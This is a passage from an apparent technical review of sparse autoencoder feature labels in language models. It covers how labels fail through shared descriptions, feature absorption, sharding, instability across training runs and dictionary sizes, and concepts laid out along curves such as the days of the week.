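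In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method based on activations and outputs ranked one feature first for this task, but switching it off barely changed the answer. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers picked this case after the fact, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit to observed activations did so in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than random guessing, perhaps because the fit used only the last token and so predicts no change for a feature that fires only earlier in the prompt.

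Guo and colleagues did not test labels, but their proof shows that activation evidence cannot guarantee a claim about a feature's effect, so such a claim needs its own test. Activation evidence can still be useful, since Huang and colleagues' most influential neurons were the ones whose activations tracked the right tokens.

A large effect can be misleading too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from its own set of features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one feature upsets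 the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, even if the feature stands for nothing in particular. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, 73% to 99.5% of the top features in the affected models had a match in the second SAE. The two Gemma 2 models did not have the problem, which is some reassurance about the Gemma results above.

### Discovery instead of control

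All of this counts against using trigger labels to control a model. *Position* (2025) argues that control is the wrong standard. It accepts that SAEs may do worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer, and it attributes the disappointing results for SAEs to tasks of this kind. It also surveys positive results from tasks where researchers don't know in advance which concepts matter and are trying to find them.

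Distinguishing a feature's trigger from its effect is useful because a label can suggest a valuable hypothesis even if it is a poor guide to controlling the model. A researcher with a large set of medical notes might find that a feature predicts an outcome, read its label and learn of a risk factor that nobody had thought to look for. The feature's effect on the language model doesn't matter for this purpose. But the label must describe the trigger accurately, so overly broad labels remain a problem, and the researcher should check the pattern against the notes.

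*Position* also proposes using SAEs to discover unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs. Whether a concept biases outputs depends on what the model does with it. A trigger label can help an auditor find a candidate, such as a feature that fires on certain surnames in job applications, but the auditor still has to change the feature or the names and see whether the decisions change.

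## One label for many features, one concept over many features

An auditor who searches a database of features for "surnames" may get a list of features with almost the same label. Changing one of them tests only that feature, and if that has no effect, the model may be relying on another feature from the list. It is also a mistake to assume that one feature labeled "surnames" covers everything the model represents about surnames.

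### Shared labels

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted shared labels in a public collection of 722 SAE features. The collection comes from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traced which features Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M use for particular tasks. Experts wrote the labels by hand, usually in three words or fewer. The collection has only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features.

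McCann then asks how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. If $F$ is a feature picked at random and $A$ is its label, the label supplies this much information about the feature:

$$I(F;A)=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.50$ bits. The sum is the average number of bits still needed to identify a feature after reading its label. It is 2.85, so the labels supply the other 6.65 bits. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for $\tfrac{101}{722}\log_2 101\approx 0.93$ of the missing bits, about a third.

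An uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$). McCann also reports an average of 3.07 features per label. This average counts each label once, and more than half of the labels apply to only one feature each. Popular labels cover many features, so a feature picked at random is in a group of about 22 with the same label.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbors

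McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same detection score if they fire on the same test texts. This follows almost directly from the definition of detection, which uses only the label and the feature's own firing. Because detection never compares a feature with the rest of the dictionary, a high score for "plural nouns" on one feature can't show that the label fits that feature any better than it fits the other 100. Lamsiyah and colleagues take up the argument in their survey, where the strongest grade of evidence for a label requires that it distinguish the feature from similar ones.

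McCann's proposed test, discrimination scoring, makes this comparison directly. For a feature $f$, it finds the $k$ features whose firing overlaps most with that of $f$. For each such neighbor $g$, it draws pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge reads the label of $f$ and estimates the probability $J(t)$ that $f$ fires on each text. The score is

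$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac1k\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big].$$

Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbor fires on plural nouns in biology. With the label "plural nouns", the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. The test also avoids EleutherAI's earlier problem with counterexamples from similar features, because only one of the two features fires on each text.

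McCann proposed the score but did not run it. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as detection. It also can't test two features that always fire together, because no text activates only one of them. Another proposal, which needs less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label, which would reduce a 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. An explainer could easily avoid this penalty by wording each feature's label slightly differently.

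A better explainer could distinguish only some of the features that share a label. In their notes on the "plural nouns" features, the experts mention algebra for one and scientific contexts for others, so longer labels could have separated these. In other notes, they list the verb forms the feature predicts, such as "are" or "were". A label that describes only what triggers a feature can't distinguish two features that fire on the same nouns but promote different verbs.

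### How common the problem is

The 82.1% figure probably doesn't hold for a whole dictionary. The features came from circuits for a few related tasks, many of which involve grammar. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she", and they cover 326 of the 722 features. A random sample of the same size would have more varied subjects and fewer shared labels. But a full dictionary contains all of a feature's neighbors, most of which a sample of a few hundred leaves out.

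Repeats across layers may also be harmless. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found groups of similar features that the model seems to just pass along the residual stream from one layer to the next. It would be reasonable to give them all the same label. McCann acknowledges that some such repetition may be informative about the model, but does not separate it from the rest. The published counts allow a rough check. In the table, a place is one component in one layer.

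| Label | Features | Places |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

"Plural nouns" has more than five features per place on average, and all ten "she" features are in the same place, so copying between layers can't explain all of the sharing.

People wrote these labels, and McCann did not measure any machine-written ones. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much, because automated explainers work from less evidence and aren't scored on telling features apart. That seems plausible, but counting identical labels would be a poor way to check. Even in the human collection, "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels, and explainers that write whole sentences will rarely produce the same one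 twice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compared machine-written labels by meaning and found that features with more similar directions tend to have more similar labels (rank correlation 0.42). We would expect this if neighboring features often share a description, but it doesn't show how many labels are interchangeable.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a count for a narrower problem, pairs of features that divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary. Three interpretability researchers used the paper's tool to look for such pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B, with labels from three language models. In one pair, the first feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and the second fires only on "state". Each label was accurate for its own feature, and a researcher could see the fault only by reading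 the two side by side.

The three sessions put 57, 18 and 42 features in this category, at most 0.35% of the dictionary. Each researcher judged between 59 and 79 pairs, and a classifier extended those judgments to the other pairs. The counts are probably too low, because the sessions caught only 23% to 44% of such features in a reference set that one of the tool's developers later labeled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Even several times as many features would be a small share of the dictionary. This doesn't contradict McCann, though, because the category excludes features that divide a concept sensibly and still get the same label.

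### Splitting and absorption

A concept can also be spread over several features, as with the "sta" pair, so that no single feature's label covers the whole concept. Researchers call this feature splitting when the concept has one feature in a small dictionary and several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features for coffee in one layer of a single SAE. A concept with a continuous range of values can also split, with each feature covering part of the range.

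Splitting a concept across several features can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word. In the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. Both features are easy to describe, and together they cover the concept "starts with L".

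When a concept is divided among several features, the feature that seems to represent it can miss some cases. In layer 3 of the same model, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S. Its F1 score as a classifier for those tokens is 0.81, so "starts with S" is the obvious label. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) easily detects the S. Instead, feature 1085 fires, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

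Chanin and colleagues showed that feature 1085 carries the first letter as well as the word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe's, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

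Both labels are misleading as a result. "Starts with S" is too broad for feature 6510, and "the word 'short'" leaves out part of what feature 1085 does.

Absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose the model has a direction $\mathbf{u}$ for "starts with S" and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$, since the word always starts with S. Now take an SAE with two features and the vectors

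$$\mathbf{w}_1=\mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v},\quad \mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{u},\qquad \mathbf{w}_2=\mathbf{v},\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are encoder and decoder vectors as before, and $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the first feature fires at strength $1-\delta$ and the second at strength 1. The reconstruction is

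$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{u}+(\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v},$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activity is $2-\delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where "starts with S" is silent on "short". Other words that start with S are unaffected.

This proof leaves out the lengths of the decoder directions, which Templeton and colleagues include in their loss. With their penalty, the activity on "short" counts as $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty.

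Chanin and colleagues also tested an SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes still fired when both features were present, but weakly. Replacing the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active latents did not prevent absorption.

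They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their absorption rate is calculated over the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. It is the share of those words for which the first-letter features are all inactive and one other feature clearly carries the letter. The measure is cautious because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features carry the letter together. It also doesn't work in the last third of the model, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token.

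A standard label test would hardly detect this gap. It takes its activating texts from places where feature 6510 fires, and "short" never causes the feature to fire. The word can count against the label only if it appears in a text where the feature never fires. If that happens in one of 50 such texts, and the scorer makes no other errors, the balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.99.

This gap matters more to someone who uses the feature as a detector. Chanin and colleagues are concerned that features for bias or deception might not activate on the cases that have a more specific feature of their own. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that information can be present even when the feature for it is inactive.

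### Two triggers, one direction

Labels can also make two features look less alike than they are. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes features that fire in different contexts but add nearly the same direction to the activation, and calls this sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and they fired together only seven times. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74.

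The researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions made the word "aim" more likely, by similar amounts, and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. But labels written from activating examples would describe two unrelated bits of grammar. Someone who switched off one feature to remove its effect would miss the other feature, which has nearly the same effect.

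Besides this single worked example, the paper compared firing patterns for many pairs of features with similar directions. In 21.5% of the pairs, the two features fired mostly in different places, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one feature fired almost only where the other did, which is compatible with absorption. Across more than 600 SAEs, near-duplicate directions were especially common among the features that contribute most to the total activity. In the typical SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average active feature.

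### Retraining the same dictionary

The boundaries between features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting values. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

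By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia MLP, and about 35% of the features in each of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight.

These figures depend on the SAE's design and training. Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap for GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with a sparsity penalty than with newer designs that keep a fixed number of features active. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it, so overlap is likely to be even lower for dictionaries with millions of features.

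Features that appear in more runs tend to have better-scoring labels, but a feature with a good label may not appear in another run. One feature, labeled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish those citations.

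Some of the instability could be harmless. *Position* reports an experiment with 80 artificial features and an SAE with room for 160. The SAE learned several good versions of each true feature, and small differences between runs decided which versions the algorithm paired up. But this doesn't seem to explain much of the Pythia result. When Paulo and Belrose let several features have the same partner, which removes the competition for partners, the share of matched features hardly changed.

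### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between dictionaries of different sizes to test whether a large enough dictionary would settle on the right set of features. They worked mostly with one layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these fires on "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information that the larger one captured.

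The other features in the larger dictionary mostly captured the same information as features in the smaller one, but some were close to several smaller-dictionary features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A six-feature dictionary can describe a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square", while a nine-feature dictionary can have one feature for every combination, so only "blue square" has to fire. Training for sparsity favors the nine-feature dictionary. The label "blue square" would be accurate and score well, although the model represents color and shape separately.

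To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from an average of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that start with a capital E. The last looks like the first-letter information that Chanin and colleagues found inside the feature for "short".

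Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of a feature like "Einstein" may not be a combination of anything simpler. The basic directions also resembled features from a small dictionary trained directly on the model. This resemblance supports the idea that large dictionaries combine what small ones represent separately, but it doesn't make the small dictionary the right one, because the small dictionary misses things like "make sure".

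Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of features exists. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A claim such as "the model has a feature for Einstein" is therefore partly about the dictionary. The claim is more convincing if the feature appears across several random seeds and dictionary sizes, although Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a feature can recur reliably and still have the wrong label.

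## Concepts laid out along curves

Some concepts have values that come in an order, such as temperatures from cold to hot or the days of the week. A network can store such a concept as a curve in activation space, with similar values close together. Researchers call this kind of curved, low-dimensional shape a concept manifold. An SAE has to represent it with straight directions, which a pipeline then labels one at a time.

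### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched SAE dictionaries for concepts laid out along curves in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, the plot for one group showed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

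A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do any two unrelated features, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell these cases apart. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because knowing a place's latitude does little to predict its longitude. On a circle, each coordinate limits the possible values of the other. Real data only meets the definition to a degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on how closely each met it. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

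They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions correctly and 125 of the 144 month questions. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation on the day's token to the point

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha)=\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. Next, they set these two coordinates to those of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer toward the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. In a separate test, phrases like "very early on Monday" landed on the Sunday side of Monday.

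*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers rather than by moving around the circle. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the sum, such as 14, or with the sum plus 100. The circle is present on the token that names the month and appears again in late layers, near the answer, but the researchers couldn't reliably find it at the layer and token where the addition happens. So the model can use the circle to bring the month into a calculation without using it to do the addition.

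### Curves in Llama 3.1 8B

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for more shapes in layer 19 of the same model. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", varied the value and plotted the activations at the last token. Temperatures and ages formed open curves, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. About 900 colors, given as hex codes, formed a bowl-shaped surface organized by hue and lightness. The researchers admit that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, since nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

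To test whether the shapes affect the model's output, they sorted the temperatures into bins, found the center of each bin and moved an activation from center to center in small steps. They had the model continue the sentence after "which is" and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" and "chilly" to "hot" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. Similar tests worked for other concepts, including colors.

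This is good evidence that position along the path affects the output, but weaker evidence that the model needs the curvature, because a straight path from cold to hot might pass through the same words in order.

### What seven correct labels leave out

Suppose a model places the days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, so that day $k$ has the activation $\mathbf{x}_k=(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7})$. An SAE has one feature per day, with the direction $\mathbf{d}_k=\mathbf{x}_k$ and the strength

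$$f_k(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}-0.7}{0.3}\right).$$

The feature fires at strength 1 on its own day. The product $\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is about 0.62 for the days next to it and negative for the others, so the feature doesn't fire on any of them. The SAE rebuilds every activation exactly. The labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on are correct, and each should get a perfect score on any of the usual tests.

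Shuffling the days around the circle, and moving each feature's direction along with its day, could put Monday between Thursday and Saturday. Each feature would still fire at strength 1 on its own day and at 0 on the rest, so the activating texts, labels and scores would stay the same. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and mirror images, and the seven labels fit all of them equally well.

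The example comes from a broader argument in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. If SAEs rebuilt activations perfectly and every label were exact, someone with only the labels could build a copy of the activation space in which the same features fire on the same texts, but they wouldn't know which direction each feature should have. Apollo Research argues that the copy would contain much less information and be less usable by a model. Supplying the directions as well would fix the copy, but they would be a huge table of numbers rather than an explanation.

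The example depends on features that don't overlap. If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 0.7, with the scale adjusted to match, Monday's feature would also fire at about 0.25 on Sunday and Tuesday. Shuffling the days would then change which texts activate it weakly. The firing pattern would therefore contain some information about the order, but an explainer given only the strongest examples would miss it.

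People who read the seven labels will probably use their own knowledge of the week to put the days in order, without noticing that they are doing so. They would do the same even if the model did not represent the days in that order. With a less familiar concept, they would not know what order to put the labels in.

### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In **compact capture**, one small, fixed group of features $S$ is enough for the whole shape:

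$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every point } \mathbf{x} \text{ on the manifold.}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, and the number of features in $S$ can't exceed the number of dimensions the shape spans, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. The features work like axes, so their relative strengths give a point's position. An explainer would probably label all of them "days of the week", but the particular day would depend on their relative strengths.

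Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features cover a manifold and each feature responds to one region. In **shattering**, each stretch of the curve has its own feature and few features fire together, as in the example with seven days. In **dilution**, several features fire at each point, the set changes gradually along the curve, and the total number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions.

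The researchers first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 48 manifolds of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 features on this data and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked the few features whose directions best matched it and checked how much of its variation those features could reconstruct.

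Compact capture worked best with about four active features. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with more. In a real model, nobody knows how many concepts are active at once, so the right setting would be hard to choose.

For the test on Llama, they trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and kept the SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance. On average, reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than the manifold has dimensions, which indicates dilution. Each feature for the days responded selectively to particular days. Most of the SAEs had some features that track the last digit of a year, firing once every ten years, and others that track the decade. Labels such as "years ending in 7" and "the 1970s" could both be accurate, but identifying 1977 would require both, and neither would show that the years form a helix.

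Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where many of the researchers work, gives two real labels from the temperature curve. The feature that fires at one end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the feature that fires at the other is labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels describe their region well. A person can guess that the two regions are opposite ends of one scale, but neither label includes this.

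Tiling may also explain some of the differences between SAEs trained on the same model. A circle can be divided into pieces in many ways, and two training runs can produce different divisions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the feature directions matched poorly. The firing patterns on points from a single manifold lined up well, though, so the shape was more stable across SAEs than the features that covered it.

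### Why training produces so many pieces

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the problem to the sparsity penalty. On a circle of radius 1, with one feature pointing along each axis, a point at 45 degrees needs a strength of 0.71 from each feature, for a total activity of 1.41. If the SAE adds a feature at 45 degrees, the total drops to 1, which lowers the penalty. A point at 22.5 degrees then has a total of 1.08, so another feature there would lower the penalty again, but by less.

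They prove that the original axes are not a minimum of the loss. Up to a constant factor, the loss favors adding directions until there are

$$N\sim\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{d-1}$$

of them, where $t$ is the distance of the points from the center, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If $t/\lambda=20$, this is about 20 directions for a circle and 400 for a sphere. An SAE that limits the number of active features, without penalizing their strength, has less reason to split a shape, as long as the limit leaves room for all its dimensions. But the Llama test included SAEs of that kind, and the average result was still dilution.

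Every feature spent on a common manifold is one that can't represent something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes serious. They assume that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold covered by $n$ features falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

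$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

In this second case, the SAE lowers its loss more by cutting common manifolds into ever finer pieces than by learning rare concepts. In a simulation with one very common manifold and many simple concepts, a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts when $\beta$ was small enough. A labeling pipeline would have to write about 97 million labels for pieces of a single concept.

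It isn't clear that real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features fire in some Gemma SAEs. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, well inside the bad range. But when the artificial points varied in their distance from the center, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension, one for each end of an axis.

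A likely reason is that an SAE feature can only compare one weighted sum with a threshold. A point 60 degrees away from the feature's direction but twice as far out gives the same sum as a point along it, so the feature can't respond only to a narrow range of angles. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof avoids this problem because it keeps all points at the same distance and assumes the best possible strengths for each one, whether or not an encoder could compute them. The circles that Engels and colleagues found vary in radius, which makes the bad case less likely. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument against the bad case but leave the question open.

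### Finding the group again

If a manifold is spread over many features, one remedy is to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing the features' directions for similarity. Bhalla and colleagues think this is a poor guide in general. Features that act as axes may be at right angles to each other, and features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. In the example with seven days, two days three steps apart have a cosine similarity of −0.90.

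Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they fire, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each feature, $s_i$ is $+1$ if the feature is active on a token and $-1$ if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between features $i$ and $j$. Two features with a positive coupling fire together more often than expected given the other features, while two with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other. With every other feature held fixed, the odds that feature $i$ is active are $e^{4J_{ij}}$ times as high when feature $j$ is active as when it isn't. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor.

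Two features can be correlated just because both tend to fire with a third. Their coupling corrects for this, since it is zero exactly when the two features are independent given all the others.

The signs of the couplings between features should differ across the three regimes. Features that capture a shape compactly fire together, so their couplings are positive. Features in a shattered shape exclude one another, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" do, so their couplings are negative. The signs are mixed in dilution. The researchers therefore group features by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, and then check whether each group's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions, as it should be for a manifold.

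Exclusion between rare features is hard to detect. If two independent features each fire on one token in 10,000, they will fire together on only one in 100 million, so their never firing together in a smaller sample is weak evidence that they exclude each other.

The researchers compared five measures of similarity between features: the cosine between their directions, the chance that one fires given that the other does, the correlation between their firing strengths, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two features fire together than chance predicts) and Ising couplings. The couplings and the conditional chance of firing separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine and correlation failed. The test was small, with only three features each for colors, days and temperature, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is better than the much simpler conditional measure. Directions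 were also good enough for Engels and colleagues to find their circles.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the method on a full dictionary of 32,768 features, without specifying what to look for. It found groups for temperature, color and political bias. It also found a group they had not known about, which they call "epistemic uncertainty." This group tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They offer it as an example of how the method can suggest hypotheses.

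They describe this kind of recovery as possible but unreliable, a workaround until a better method exists. Many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of couplings. They found dilution in Llama, and that is the regime where the groups are least distinct.

### Learning groups instead of single directions

Dalili and Mahdavi propose changing the SAE so that no one has to reassemble the pieces. In their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), each unit is a small group of vectors. For each activation, the SASA keeps the few groups that respond most strongly and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize activity inside a group, so splitting a circle between groups has no advantage. A penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. They prove that, under simplified conditions with one active group at a time, the best solution puts the whole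 shape in a single group.

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years contained 35 features in total. One SASA group with six vectors responds to days, months, years and seasons, separates the four categories and places the seasons in cyclic order. SASA also reduced the average absorption rate on the first-letter test from 37.2% to 6.6% in GPT-2 and from 24.0% to 18.3% in Mistral 7B, although it trained on half as much text.

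"Expressions of time" may be an accurate label for this group, but it is much less specific than "Monday". The rest of the information is in the position within the group. Dalili and Mahdavi have no automatic way to interpret that position, so they often had to inspect the layout by hand.

Bilinear autoencoders, the subject of *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), change what a single unit can compute. A bilinear unit can multiply weighted sums of the activation's coordinates together, which allows expressions like

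$$(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2+(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 .$$

If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1 and lie at right angles in the plane of the days, this expression has the same value at every point on the circle. One unit can therefore detect that the text is about some day of the week. Researchers can also use a unit's weights to work out the shape it responds to, without running text through the model.

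Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, report that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in language models and that combining such units improves reconstruction. They trained autoencoders with different assumptions about geometry and found that the autoencoders recovered the same subspace from different dictionary entries. Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar when they compared ordinary SAEs. This suggests that labeling a subspace may be better than labeling any of the entries that cover it.

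### Describing a shape

After a method finds a group, someone still has to work out what its shape means. In most of these studies, researchers did this by looking at a plot, which won't scale to thousands of groups. An explainer could read texts taken in order along a curve and describe what changes, but its prompt would have to indicate that the texts are ordered. A standard prompt, which shows a feature's strongest examples, doesn't do this.

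*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model decides where to break a line of text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The model represents this count along a curve that many attention heads build together. Individual features divide the curve into pieces, and the paper calls the extra work of interpreting them a "complexity tax". Describing the curve by a single quantity, the character count, made some steps easier to follow, such as how the model detects that it is near the end of a line. But the researchers already had a name for the quantity, which someone would still have to find for a group like "epistemic uncertainty".

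The usual scores don't measure whether a description of a shape is right, since the example with seven days gets a perfect score whatever order the days are in. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2, SASA had an automated interpretability score of 0.833, while two ordinary designs scored 0.831 and 0.840, even though SASA had much less absorption than either.

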